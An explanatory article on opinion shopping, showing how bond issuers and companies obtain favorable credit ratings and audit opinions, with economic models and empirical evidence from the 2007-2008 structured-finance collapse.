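# Opinion Shopping: How Clients Obtain Favorable Credit Ratings, Audit Opinions and AI Advice, and How to Prevent It

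## Who chooses and pays the people who rate bonds and audit accounts

Opinion shopping means seeking a judge who will give the opinion one wants, either by switching judges or by collecting several opinions and showing only the most favorable. Companies do it with the auditors who check their accounts, and sellers of bonds do it with the agencies that grade them. Accountants have known about the problem since at least 1926, when George O. May, who led the firm Price, Waterhouse & Co., addressed it in a speech (Rietberg, 1988, *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping*).

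In a more recent case, Eric Kolchinsky spent most of 2007 running the group at the rating agency Moody's that rated collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) backed by subprime mortgage bonds. A CDO is a security whose income comes from a pool of bonds, loans or pieces of other such securities. In *Statement and Testimony by Eric Kolchinsky Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Kolchinsky (2010) told the commission, which Congress had set up to investigate the crisis, that he had managed to refuse one deal in all his time in that job. The banker then enlisted another agency and "received the two AAA ratings he was looking for". AAA is the highest grade.

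Refusing to rate a deal had once been easier at Moody's. In 2000 Kolchinsky advised against rating a deal built only on telecommunications loans, and his managers praised the work although Moody's lost the fee. By 2007 senior managers were circulating market-share figures by email, and every missed deal had to be justified. Fortune's *Moody's and the chocolate factory* (2010) reported from the hearing that bankers, who used to send their documents a month or two before a deal closed, were now sending them days before, or even afterward. Another former Moody's executive, Froeba (2010), told the commission that where revenue was at stake, "Moody's best answer could never be much better than its competitors' worst answers."

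Kolchinsky was not a neutral witness, since Moody's had offered him a demotion in 2007, about six weeks after he objected to rating new CDOs on subprime grades he knew were out of date. His written statement did not name the deal he refused or say how it later performed. We also can't tell from his account what the other agency did. It may have applied its usual standards and honestly reached a higher grade, in which case the banker was rating shopping and the agency did nothing wrong. Or it may have softened its opinion to win the fee, which economists call catering. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, point out that the two are hard to distinguish, because an agency is under pressure to cater only when its client is free to shop.

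### What the two kinds of opinion are for

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how risky a debt is, given as a letter grade. The grades run from AAA, the safest, down to C, according to the US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Investors use them because studying every bond themselves would cost too much. In structured finance, bankers pool loans or bonds and divide the income into slices of different risk. Few investors could have studied these products themselves. According to Kolchinsky, hardly anyone outside the issuers, the bankers and the agencies understood them.

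Regulators also relied on ratings. Under the US capital rules in force when Kolchinsky testified, banks needed less capital to hold structured securities with higher ratings. The rules did not define AAA or specify whether a rating should measure the probability of default or the expected loss. These can differ considerably, since a bond may be unlikely to default but lose nearly all its value if it does. Many pension and money market funds could hold only highly rated securities. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled US financial regulation, required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, but state insurance regulators still use them.

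An audit opinion is an accountant's signed judgment on whether a company's financial statements fairly present its position under accepted accounting standards. Rietberg sets out four kinds:

- An unqualified opinion, usually called a clean one, means that the statements are fair.
- A qualified opinion means that they are fair except for, or subject to, some stated problem.
- An adverse opinion means that they are not fair.
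- A disclaimer means that the auditor could not reach a view, generally for lack of information.

Researchers call an opinion modified if it carries a qualification or a warning. One such warning is the going-concern opinion, which US auditors must give when they have substantial doubt that the company can stay in business. Share prices tend to fall after a modified opinion and executives suffer for it, according to earlier research cited in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* Managers often own shares or options, so they lose money when the price falls.

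US securities law has required audited accounts from companies that offer securities to the public since 1933. Congress briefly considered a corps of government auditors that year, but dropped the idea after accountants testified that private firms would do the work better and more cheaply. When a senator asked Colonel A. H. Carter, president of the New York accountants' society, who audited the auditors, he replied, "Our conscience." The *Staff Report on Auditor Independence* (1994), published by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recounts the exchange. By then more than 13,000 public companies filed audited accounts with the SEC every year. Its staff had reviewed about 3,058 companies' statements in 1992, and it left the testing behind the numbers to the auditors. Rietberg notes that the SEC also refused, as a matter of policy, to accept a filing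 with anything other than an unqualified opinion, so a company that could not settle a dispute with its auditor had a serious problem.

### How the judged party came to pay

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Business did poorly after 1929, when the agencies had failed to foresee the fall in bond prices, and it stagnated for decades. In the early 1970s the agencies switched to the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a bond hires and pays the agency that rates it. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) repeats the usual explanation, that photocopiers let subscribers pass ratings to people who hadn't paid for them. Issuers don't mind such copying, because they want as many investors as possible to see a good rating.

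The issuer, or the bank arranging the sale, both chooses the rating agency and pays it, but has few agencies to choose from. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) estimated that Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch had issued about 94% of outstanding structured-finance ratings. An agency that turned down a deal could guess which rival would get it.

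Auditors have no comparable history of payment by readers. The company hires, pays and retains its auditor. When Rietberg wrote, a company could replace its auditor at any time, for virtually any reason or none. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved the power to hire, pay and dismiss the auditor of a listed US company from the managers to the audit committee, a group of independent directors. But the company still provides the money, and the committee can still choose another firm.

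A company that dismisses its auditor must report this publicly on Form 8-K and ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with the stated reasons (SEC, 2008). In a routine case from September 2008, reproduced on the blog of the legal educator PLI, an audit committee engaged PricewaterhouseCoopers, and the company stated that it had not consulted the firm beforehand on the matters the rules list, such as disputed accounting questions.

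### From a pool of loans to a published rating

Rating a CDO involves far more negotiation than rating an ordinary bond, because the banker can redesign the product until it gets the desired rating. For example, suppose a CDO is built from ten loans of $10 million each, and a loan in default repays nothing. The underwriter, the bank arranging the deal, places the loans in a company created to hold them. That company sells three tranches, or slices, that differ in their order of repayment. Losses use up the bottom tranche first, then the middle one, and reach the senior tranche only when both are gone.

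| Tranche | Size | Starts to lose money at | Chance of loss if each loan has a 10% risk of default | Chance of loss if each loan has a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $70 million | the fourth default | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Middle | $20 million | the second default | 26.4% | 45.6% |
| Bottom | $10 million | the first default | 65.1% | 80.3% |

Suppose an agency gives AAA to any tranche with less than a 2% chance of loss, though a real AAA allows far less risk. An analyst who thinks each loan has a 10% risk of default can give AAA to the whole $70 million. An analyst at a rival agency who puts that risk at 15% would want the senior tranche cut to $60 million, so that it loses money only if at least five loans default, which has a 1.0% chance of happening. The banker prefers the larger AAA tranche because buyers of AAA debt accept the lowest interest.

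The table also assumes that the loans fail independently. If all ten always failed together, the senior tranche would lose money 10% of the time even on the more hopeful estimate. So the grade depends on the risk of each loan and the tendency of loans to fail together, and nobody can observe either directly. Moody's and S&P estimated them by different criteria and used the estimates in different models.

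The underwriter first proposes a structure and sends it to the rating agencies with the legal documents. Its staff then keep in close touch with the agencies' analysts and try to talk them out of objections. The agencies do not discuss the deal with each other, but according to Griffin and colleagues, the underwriter may selectively tell one agency what another has indicated.

At this stage the issuer receives a shadow rating, a preliminary grade that only the issuer and the agency see. The issuer pays to make it official and public. Before the Dodd-Frank Act, an underwriter who disliked the grade could pay a small contract-breaking fee to keep it hidden and then use another agency's rating, or change the security's structure and ask again. Skreta and Veldkamp note that the exact product an agency first rated seldom reaches the market, so a rejected grade often belongs to a security that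 was never issued in that exact form.

Once the issuer has its ratings, the prospectus often names the agencies and the ratings they will give, and the deal's manager finishes buying the assets in the pool. A surveillance team at each agency then monitors the CDO and revises the rating when necessary. Filling a pool with actual bonds took months, but later deals used credit default swaps, contracts that pay out like insurance on a bond, and could be filled in a week. Kolchinsky said this left analysts much less time to examine the deals.

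### Three forms of shopping, and the honest second opinion

*Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* quotes the SEC's definition of opinion shopping: a company looks for an auditor who will support an accounting treatment that serves its reporting goals, "even though that treatment might frustrate reliable reporting". It is normal for a company to want a favorable treatment, but it is a problem if the treatment would mislead readers of the accounts. The definition also covers more than the search for a clean opinion, because a lenient auditor can let a company report higher profits and still give the accounts a clean opinion. The SEC wrote the definition for auditors, but the same conduct occurs with credit ratings, and it takes three forms.

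In selective disclosure, a client obtains several opinions and shows only the best, as an issuer could with shadow ratings. The client doesn't have to dispute any rater's opinion. Even if every rater is honest, the published grade will tend to be too high because the low ones stay private.

Most people think of opinion shopping as replacing one auditor with another. Broadview Financial, a savings and loan holding company, booked a $4 million fee from a land sale as income, although the money came from a loan Broadview itself had made to finance the purchase. When its auditors learned this, they told the company to restate its accounts. Broadview instead approached four other firms among the "Big Eight" that then dominated the profession, and ended its search at one that accepted its treatment of the fee, as SEC commissioner Peters (1985) described in *The Accounting Profession*. The company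 later restated its accounts in a settlement with the SEC, without admitting or denying guilt.

A client may get the opinion it wants by threatening to leave, without actually leaving. Gary Witt, another former Moody's manager, told the inquiry commission that underwriters were "more than willing to use the threat of dropping an agency", in testimony that Griffin and colleagues quote. Rietberg thought this pressure was more pervasive in auditing than actual switching, and observed that an auditor may feel it even without a threat, because it knows that other firms would sign. Successful shopping can therefore mean "sticking with the auditor the firm already has", in the words of the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019). In that case, the client has no change of auditor to report on an 8-K.

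Accountants have defended the search for other views by comparing it to a patient's second opinion. The comparison is partly fair, because accounting standards leave room for judgment and two competent auditors can disagree in good faith. Rietberg responds that a patient wants to learn what is wrong, while a client shopping for an opinion already knows which answer it wants. The patient also lives with the result, whereas the people who act on an audit are mostly creditors and investors who took no part in the search. Disclosure could serve as a practical test, since a client who sincerely wants a second opinion has little reason to hide the less welcome one from the people who will rely on the audit.

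Many companies change auditors for reasons unrelated to the audit opinion. In the 1980s Biotech Capital, a small venture-capital company, asked four firms to bid for an audit that had cost it $40,000 to $45,000 a year, and the winner offered $12,500. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company has moved to a cheaper auditor or a more pliable one, and the new auditor may be both.

People who rely on a bond rating, an audit report or an outside evaluation of an AI system can rarely tell from the document how many evaluators the client approached, what the others concluded, or what the author stood to lose by objecting. They have to judge from whatever evidence is available whether the client shopped for the opinion. If they also have a say in how the next opinion is produced, they can try to change who chooses the evaluator, who pays, and which opinions the client may keep private.

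## How the freedom to choose biases the opinion

The published grade ends up higher than the evidence supports both when clients shop among honest opinions and when judges cater to clients, but a remedy for one problem may do nothing about the other.

### Picking the best of several honest ratings

Skreta and Veldkamp built a model of rating shopping in which agencies always rate honestly. An issuer wants to sell an asset that will pay an amount u, which the buyers don't know. Each of two agencies studies the asset and gives it a rating, θ, equal to u plus a random error. The errors have a mean of zero, so neither agency is too generous or too strict on average. The variance of the errors, σ², measures how widely the ratings scatter around u.

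The issuer pays a small fee to see a first shadow rating and then decides whether to buy a second. Next it decides whether to publish both ratings, one or neither, and pays another fee for each rating it publishes. It then auctions the asset.

Suppose the asset is really worth 10 and each agency's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The higher of the two ratings equals their average plus half the gap between them. Over many deals their average comes to 10, while the gap between two independent ratings averages 2/√π, or about 1.13. The higher rating therefore averages 10.56, although both agencies are honest and neither leans upward. The excess grows with the number of ratings the issuer can choose from:

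| Ratings obtained | Average excess of the best one, in standard deviations | Chance that it is too high | Chance that it is too high by more than one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 88% | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 97% | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9% | 82% |

If an agency's typical error is one notch on the rating scale, an issuer that picks the higher of two ratings gets one about half a notch too high on average. If it picks the highest of five, the rating is more than a full notch too high.

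These figures assume that the agencies make independent errors. If half of the error variance comes from a mistake that both agencies share, the average excess for two ratings falls from 0.56 to 0.40, because the issuer is choosing between ratings that differ less. The shared mistake distorts both ratings even without shopping. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Skreta and Veldkamp cite agencies that all underestimated how often home loans would default together. They add that complexity alone would make some ratings too high and others too low. For most ratings to be too high, the agencies must share a mistake or someone must select the favorable ratings.

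An issuer won't always hide the lower rating. Buyers dislike risk, and a second rating makes them more certain of what they are buying. In the model they pay a price per share of

p = (E − ρVx) / r

where E is the payoff they expect, V is the variance around it, x is the number of shares on sale, ρ measures how much they dislike risk, and r is the return on a safe asset. A second rating always lowers V, which raises the price. A low second rating also lowers E, which reduces it.

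With the numbers from Skreta and Veldkamp's example, an issuer hides the lower of two ratings only when the agencies disagree enough to make that worthwhile. The example has 2.5 shares of an asset that buyers expect to pay 10, with a variance of 0.5. It sets r at 1.03 and ρ at 1, and publishing a rating costs 0.3. Suppose again that the agencies' errors have a standard deviation of 1. If both private ratings are 10, the issuer earns 22.15 after publication fees by showing both and 21.95 by showing one, so it shows both. If they are 11 and 9, showing both still earns 22.15, but showing only the 11 earns 22.76, so it hides the 9. An outsider who saw both ratings would value the asset the same in either case, because they average 10.

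### Why harder assets invite more shopping

Agencies disagree more about assets that are hard to judge. In the CDO example above, one analyst put the default risk of the loans at 10% and another at 15%, and either could have defended the figure. Two analysts looking at a large company with a long record of paying its debts would disagree less. Skreta and Veldkamp define a more complex asset as one with noisier ratings (a larger σ²).

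More noise gives the issuer a better top rating to show, but it also gives buyers less reason to care about any rating. A sensible buyer combines the rating with what it already believed, and puts less weight on the rating as the noise increases. If the issuer always publishes the better of two ratings and buyers take it at face value, the example's figures give these results:

| Standard deviation of the agencies' errors | Average excess in the better of two ratings | Weight buyers put on the rating | Average rise in the payoff they expect |
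|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 93% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 67% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 33% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 11% | 0.13 |

The error in the rating keeps growing down the table, but its effect on what buyers believe rises and then falls. An issuer gains little from a high grade that everyone regards as close to a guess. In the full model, where the issuer also weighs the fees, an average issuer buys one shadow rating for a simple asset, two for a harder one, then one again as difficulty increases further. Once the standard deviation reaches about 2, it buys no ratings, so the bias disappears.

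This may explain why the problem appeared when it did. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the early 1970s without an obvious upward bias, so the payment arrangement alone can't explain a sudden problem three decades later. But the mix of products had changed. Issuers sold less than $10 billion of structured-finance CDOs in 2000 and nearly $200 billion in 2006. On Skreta and Veldkamp's account, issuers had always had an incentive to shop for ratings, but it was small until they sold products complex enough for the agencies to disagree about.

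The issuer can also make its product harder to rate. If it had to publish every rating it obtained, it would prefer a simple asset, because clearer information raises the price. If it can hide ratings, it may do better with a complicated asset that gives it a wider range of ratings to choose from. Shopping could therefore lead issuers to create more complicated assets, which would lead to more shopping.

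More competition among agencies makes the bias worse, or at best leaves it unchanged if issuers don't consult the new agency. Each additional agency gives issuers another chance at a high rating, and competition may also lower the price of shadow ratings, so that issuers sample more of them. The effect shrinks as more agencies enter. Going from one rating to two raises the best one by 0.56 standard deviations, and going from two to three raises it by another 0.28.

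All of this shows only what shopping could do. Skreta and Veldkamp say in their slides that they did not try to prove the bias existed, and they acknowledge in their paper that the failures of 2007 and 2008 might have been bad luck that hit many similar assets at once. The tests on actual CDOs came later.

### When buyers can allow for the selection

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, buyers overpay because they treat the best rating as if it were the only one. A buyer who knew that the issuer had picked the better of two ratings could subtract 0.56 standard deviations from it and pay about the right price on average.

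Informed buyers might stop the shopping. Suppose everyone knows that each issuer has obtained two ratings, and publishing them is free. When an issuer publishes only one, buyers assume that the other was bad. An issuer whose second rating was only slightly lower therefore gains by publishing it, because buyers would otherwise assume it was worse. Once those issuers have published both ratings, buyers think even less of the issuers that still show only one, so the best of these have a reason to publish too. This continues until nearly all the ratings are public, a process economists call unraveling.

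The argument assumes that buyers know a second rating exists, but they usually don't. Francesco Sangiorgi and Chester Spatt later built a model around this problem. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute the buyers' ignorance to their experience. The track record of ratings came mostly from simple assets, for which agencies agreed and shopping hardly mattered. Even a careful investor would have found little bias in that record, and would have needed years of results from the new products to detect the change.

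Discounting a selected rating also doesn't recover the information in the hidden one. A buyer who sees both ratings can average them, which halves the error variance of a single rating. A buyer who sees only the better one, and corrects it perfectly for the selection, still has about 68% of a single rating's error variance. So buyers who know exactly what the issuer did won't overpay on average, but they will misjudge individual assets more often than if they had seen both ratings.

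### Pressure on the rating agency

In an April 2007 email, an analyst at one of the main rating agencies wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The analyst does not seem to be describing an honest opinion that happened to be high. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency that can misreport what it finds.

In their model, an investment is either good or bad, with equal odds. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability d. The agency first announces its fee, F. It then examines the investment and receives a private signal that is correct with probability a, between a half and one. It shows the issuer a report, which may not match the signal, and the issuer pays only if it publishes the report. Investors see whatever the issuer publishes and decide how much to buy.

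No issuer will pay to publish a bad rating, so an agency that reports bad news honestly earns nothing from the deal. If it calls a bad prospect good, it collects the fee, but it risks a default that exposes it. Investors who catch the agency lying ignore its ratings from then on, which costs it future profits worth L. After a bad signal, the investment is really bad with probability a, and then defaults with probability d. The agency therefore inflates the rating whenever

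F > a × d × L

Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time and half of all bad investments default. An inflated rating then has a 40% chance of ending in a default, which exposes the agency. With a fee of $1 million, the agency will be honest only if its future business is worth more than $2.5 million. If a boom cuts the default rate of bad investments to 20%, the chance of exposure drops to 16%, and the same agency will be honest only if its future business is worth more than $6.25 million.

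The fee an agency can charge for a good rating depends on who is investing. Sophisticated investors, such as a hedge fund with its own money at stake, might understand the agency's incentives. Others take ratings at face value, and Bolton and colleagues suggest pension fund managers as an example because their pay depends only slightly on how the assets perform. Sophisticated investors learn nothing from a good rating if the agency always gives good ratings, so only trusting investors will pay more for an investment because of it. The more trusting investors there are, the more the issuer gains from the rating and the more the agency can charge. Bolton and colleagues expect trusting investors to be more common in booms, which makes inflating ratings more tempting. They also find that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings larger deals or returns often.

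The effect of better analysis is less clear. A more accurate signal makes a lie more likely to be exposed, but it also makes trusting investors value a good rating more, which raises the fee an agency can earn by lying.

Adding a second agency also has mixed effects. A second good rating is worth less to an issuer than the first, so each agency can charge less and has less to gain from inflating its ratings. But each also expects smaller future profits, so it has less to lose by inflating. The issuer can also now shop for ratings. Suppose both agencies are honest and each is right 80% of the time. They will disagree on 32% of deals, and the issuer will then publish only the good rating. A trusting investor will conclude that the investment has an 80% chance of being good, although the two reports together imply a 50% chance. Bolton and colleagues find that, for a wide range of values, the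 market works less well with two agencies than with one, even though two agencies produce more information.

Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default, investors can tell for certain whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. They call this assumption "somewhat extreme", and it may make the agency look more honest than it is. A real agency can nearly always say that its rating model failed, and outsiders who can't disprove this may not punish the agency at all. A better chance of being excused lowers the expected penalty for lying, just as a lower chance of default does.

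### Future fees and the auditor's independence

An auditor gets paid whether or not its opinion pleases the client, so a single engagement gives it less reason to favor the client than a rating agency has. The pressure to favor the client comes from the engagements that might follow. DeAngelo (1981) explained how competition for clients could create this pressure in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, and Simunic and Stein (1986) set out that argument step by step in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*.

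An auditor has much to learn about a new client, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Suppose the first costs $100,000 and each later one $60,000. A client that changed auditors would have to pay for that learning again, so it is willing to pay its existing auditor $75,000 a year. Over the four years after the first audit, the auditor makes a $60,000 profit. Firms competing for a new client can foresee this profit, so they bid the price of the first audit down to about $40,000, which is below cost. Accountants call this low-balling. The $12,500 bid that won Biotech Capital's audit may have been an example.

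By the end of the first year the auditor has lost $60,000 that it can recover only if the client stays, so the client can put pressure on it by threatening to leave. The low first bid shows that firms expected to profit later, but the client's leverage comes from the later profit, not the bid. So a rule against low first-year fees would leave an auditor with just as much to lose.

DeAngelo saw the same profits as a reason for large audit firms to resist. An auditor caught covering up for one client may lose others, because those clients are paying for a signature that readers trust. Suppose the firm in the example has 100 such clients, and a cover-up has a 5% chance of being discovered and driving the rest away. The expected loss is $297,000, far more than the $60,000 at stake with the client asking for the cover-up. For a firm with three clients, the expected loss is only $6,000. In DeAngelo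 (1981), *Auditor size and audit quality*, the other clients' fees work like a bond that the auditor forfeits if it is caught cheating. She defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor will both find a breach in the client's accounts and report it, and the bond mainly affects whether the auditor reports it.

Simunic and Stein doubted several steps in the reasoning. The argument about low-balling depends on audits becoming much cheaper as the auditor gains experience with a client, which nobody had shown at the time. They also found the connection between a firm's size and its ability to discover a breach very vague. A large firm has more to lose by staying silent about a problem, but that doesn't make its staff better at finding one.

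### How far reputation protects the reader

Rating agencies and audit firms answered that their own interest should keep them honest, even though the people they judge pay them. They sell credibility, and a client gains nothing by paying for an opinion that nobody believes. One client's fee is a small part of a large firm's income, while a scandal can threaten all of it. Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* supports this view with a model in which reputation leads agencies to give sound ratings although issuers pay for them. It places more of the blame on regulators for relying on ratings. Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) argues that having fees spread across many clients protects an auditor's judgment.

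The best evidence for this view among auditors comes from *Does Size Matter* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000), which argues that the effect of fees should be looked for in local offices, not across whole firms as in earlier research. At each of the Big Five firms that then dominated auditing, the largest client made up less than 0.2% of the total sales of all the companies the firm audited. Within a local office, the average client accounted for about 8%. These offices signed the contracts and wrote the reports, and losing a big client could mean staff cuts and lower pay for the partners.

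Reynolds and Francis matched 6,747 American companies to 499 local audit offices, using accounts for 1996. They then concentrated on 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, which had a real chance of receiving a going-concern warning. Auditors had issued one to 224 of them, about 9%. After allowing for financial distress, company size and other factors, an office's most important clients were more likely to receive the warning. In the wider sample, auditors also gave important clients less room to adjust their reported profits. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to fear of lawsuits and damage to the firm's reputation, since both risks are greater when a prominent client fails. Damages for a 10% fall in the value of General Motors could have exceeded a Big Five firm's annual worldwide revenue.

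This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that auditors simply give way to whoever pays most. But Reynolds and Francis couldn't see the fees, so they estimated each client's importance from the logarithm of its sales. Taking logarithms shrinks the difference between a giant and a medium-sized company, so their measure partly reflects how few public clients an office had. They also had no data on consulting income, which the SEC was proposing to restrict when Francis sent it the paper. A year later Enron failed, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, soon went under. The penalty for losing a reputation was evidently real, but the risk of it hadn't kept Andersen out of trouble.

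In the model in *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. Bolton and colleagues explain that an agency can build trust by being accurate and then profit from that trust by inflating ratings. A good record therefore doesn't guarantee that the next rating is sound, and may be what makes inflating it profitable.

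Mathis and colleagues support their account with the rising share of subprime mortgage securities that the three main agencies rated AAA over the preceding eight years. This fits their model but is fairly weak evidence, since issuers were also learning to design securities that just met the agencies' criteria. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro add in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that the value of a reputation changes with fee income, default rates and the competition to hire analysts, so an agency that behaved well in a quiet market may have different incentives in a busy one.

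Arruñada reaches a different verdict from Mathis and colleagues, but both rely on much the same condition. Reputation protects readers when the judge has plenty of other income that it would lose by cheating. Someone relying on an opinion learns more from how much of the judge's income depends on this client, and on this kind of work, than from how respected the judge is. It also matters whether this is measured for the whole firm or for the office that signs the report, as Reynolds and Francis showed, because the firm may be well diversified when the office is not.

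Even if reputation works perfectly, people who buy ratings can still choose which ones to reveal. Cole and Cooley acknowledge that some distortion will therefore always remain.

### When a client changes auditors for an honest reason

Dye (1991), in *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement*, showed that a company may dismiss its auditor after an unfavorable opinion because it knows more than the auditor does, even though the dismissal looks like opinion shopping. In the model, if the company and the auditor have the same information and can convey it through the accounts, the company generally keeps its auditor. If the company knows more and the accounts reflect only what the auditor knows, the company is more likely to change auditors the better its own information is and the worse the auditor's is.

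For instance, a manufacturer might be close to signing a contract that would rescue it, but have no evidence yet that an auditor could accept. The auditor therefore prepares to warn that the company may fail. The managers sincerely believe the warning is wrong and look for an audit firm that will disagree with it. If they are right, the first auditor's warning would have misled readers of the accounts.

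The managers' explanation is weak evidence, because a company that was merely shopping would say the same thing. Whether the companies later fail is more informative. If companies usually change auditors because they know their own prospects better than the auditor does, those that escape a warning should fail less often than similar companies that received one. If they are shopping, they should fail about as often as the old auditor's doubts implied. This comparison is imperfect, because avoiding a warning may itself help a company borrow and survive.

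A new auditor may also give a more favorable opinion even when the client did not seek one. *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching* (Management Science) models an existing auditor who knows how difficult or risky a client is to audit and a rival bidder who does not. The existing auditor asks difficult clients for a high fee, so the rival tends to win clients that are worse than it expected, which economists call the winner's curse. Auditors are also most likely to approve favorable accounts by mistake when the client is difficult. Companies that switch therefore pay less on average and receive more favorable reports, even if they only wanted a cheaper audit.

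### Telling shopping from catering

An asset's complexity is a poor clue to which mechanism is biasing its rating. Skreta and Veldkamp point out in their CEPR column that complexity encourages both, because it makes honest raters disagree and gives a rater under pressure more room to justify a higher grade.

Since only catering changes the opinion itself, the most direct test is to compare a rater's conclusion with what its own methods would have produced, if a researcher can obtain both. Where that isn't possible, the models lead to other predictions that can be checked:

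| What to examine | If clients shop among honest opinions | If judges cater to clients |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's grade, compared with its own model and criteria | The grade follows them | The grade is higher than they support |
| Assets with one published rating, compared with equally graded assets that have two | The single-rated assets do worse, because a low rating may be missing | No such gap is needed, since both raters may have bent |
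| Large and repeat clients | The rater applies its usual standards | The rater is more lenient, unless fear for its reputation outweighs the fees |
| A boom in which assets are no harder to judge | Little change | Standards loosen as defaults become rarer |
| A client that consults only its existing auditor | No bias from selection | The opinion may be too lenient, with no change of auditor to reveal it |
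| A rule that clients must publish every opinion they obtain | The bias disappears if the rule is obeyed | The bias remains |
| A fee paid in advance, whatever the conclusion | The bias remains | The immediate temptation goes, but the wish for repeat business remains |

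## Testing for shopping in the structured-finance ratings of 2008

Between January and late September 2008, Moody's lowered its ratings on structured-finance securities 36,880 times, by an average of 5.6 notches. Nearly a third of these downgrades were of securities rated AAA. By comparison, in the 2002 downturn Moody's downgraded 30% of corporate bonds, but by an average of only 1.8 notches. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, drew these figures from Moody's records and took them as a sign that the original structured-finance ratings were too high.

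Shopping, catering and honest mistakes about mortgages could each have caused the downgrades, possibly all at once. Researchers couldn't tell these causes apart by counting downgrades, so they looked for evidence that would differ depending on the cause.

### Did securities with only one rating do worse?

If issuers shop for ratings, securities with one published rating should do worse than equally graded ones with two. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on 30,499 securities, mostly mortgage-backed, held by 534 CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007. They compared each security's original rating with its rating in January 2008.

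| Ratings at issue | Share of all securities | Share downgraded by January 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 12.8% |
| Two | 59% | 16.2% |
| Three | 27% | 21.8% |

The remaining 8% had no rating. After Benmelech and Dlugosz allowed for age and type, securities with a single rating were 6 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, depending on the comparison group. Among AAA securities, the estimate was 13.8 points in one comparison and 7.7 in another, though the lower figure could have been due to chance. Without adjustment for age and type, securities with more ratings had worse results. Nearly three-quarters of the single-rated securities dated from 2005 or earlier, before the worst mortgages, compared with about half of the others. Securities backed by home equity loans, a category that included subprime mortgages, made up about three-quarters of those with three ratings and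 less than a quarter of those with one.

A case from December 2005 shows how this could happen with an honest agency. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt had assumed that defaults in different industries were unrelated, which allowed larger AAA tranches than other agencies would accept. When S&P updated its criteria, it put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list for possible downgrades. Fourteen of those deals had ratings only from S&P. Mark Adelson, an analyst at Nomura Securities, thought their issuers had probably shopped for the most lenient model.

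Shopping of this kind can explain only a small part of the collapse, because 86% of the securities had two or three ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz drew the same conclusion. Their test can't distinguish a bad rating that the issuer hid from a rating it never requested. It also misses shopping that ends with two published ratings, such as when an issuer threatens to drop one of two agencies and both become more lenient.

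Griffin and colleagues made the same comparison for CDO tranches themselves and found the opposite. They examined 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. Of that AAA capital, 84.7% had ratings from both Moody's and S&P. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, the two agreed on 96.3% of the capital.

Buyers valued a second rating enough to accept yields about 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points lower on CDOs that both agencies had rated. On an average deal, even the smaller reduction was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer, roughly three times the typical fee for a new rating.

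By 2010, CDOs rated by both agencies were nevertheless much more likely than those rated by only one to have declared an event of default, a formal notice that a deal has broken a condition in its prospectus, such as paying interest on time. After Griffin and colleagues allowed for the type of collateral and year of issue, the odds for single-rated deals were 0.28 times those for dual-rated deals. For example, if 30% of dual-rated deals defaulted, about 11% of similar single-rated deals would have done so. Most of the difference came from CDOs issued in 2006 and 2007. S&P also downgraded dual-rated deals more, but Moody's downgraded the two groups about equally once the researchers allowed for the yields that buyers had demanded.

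The two studies measured different things. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked at bonds that CDO managers had selected for their CDOs, and their data ended before many of the worst downgrades. *Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) used the same database to compare bonds inside CDOs with similar bonds outside them. Given the same initial rating, the bonds inside CDOs were downgraded at least twice as severely. Some bonds were both held as assets in ordinary CDOs and referenced by synthetic ones, which take on a bond's risk without owning it. These bonds performed worst, although they had an average of 2.5 ratings, compared with 2.1 for bonds outside CDOs. Someone was evidently picking the weaker bonds within each grade, and the additional ratings did not reveal their weakness.

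Dual-rated CDO tranches performed worse than single-rated ones, which is hard to explain by shopping alone because shopping would produce the opposite pattern. But this doesn't prove that the agencies catered to issuers. Only about 11% of tranches had a single rating, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't see. Issuers may also have bought second ratings mainly for marginal deals, where investors needed more reassurance.

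### How far the agencies disagreed in private

Moody's and S&P nearly always published the same grade, so Griffin and colleagues looked at how each had reached it. For 716 CDOs, they found early monitoring reports from both agencies that included the assumptions behind the ratings. The agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30.3% on average. Their estimates of default correlation, the tendency of assets to fail together, differed by 57.2%.

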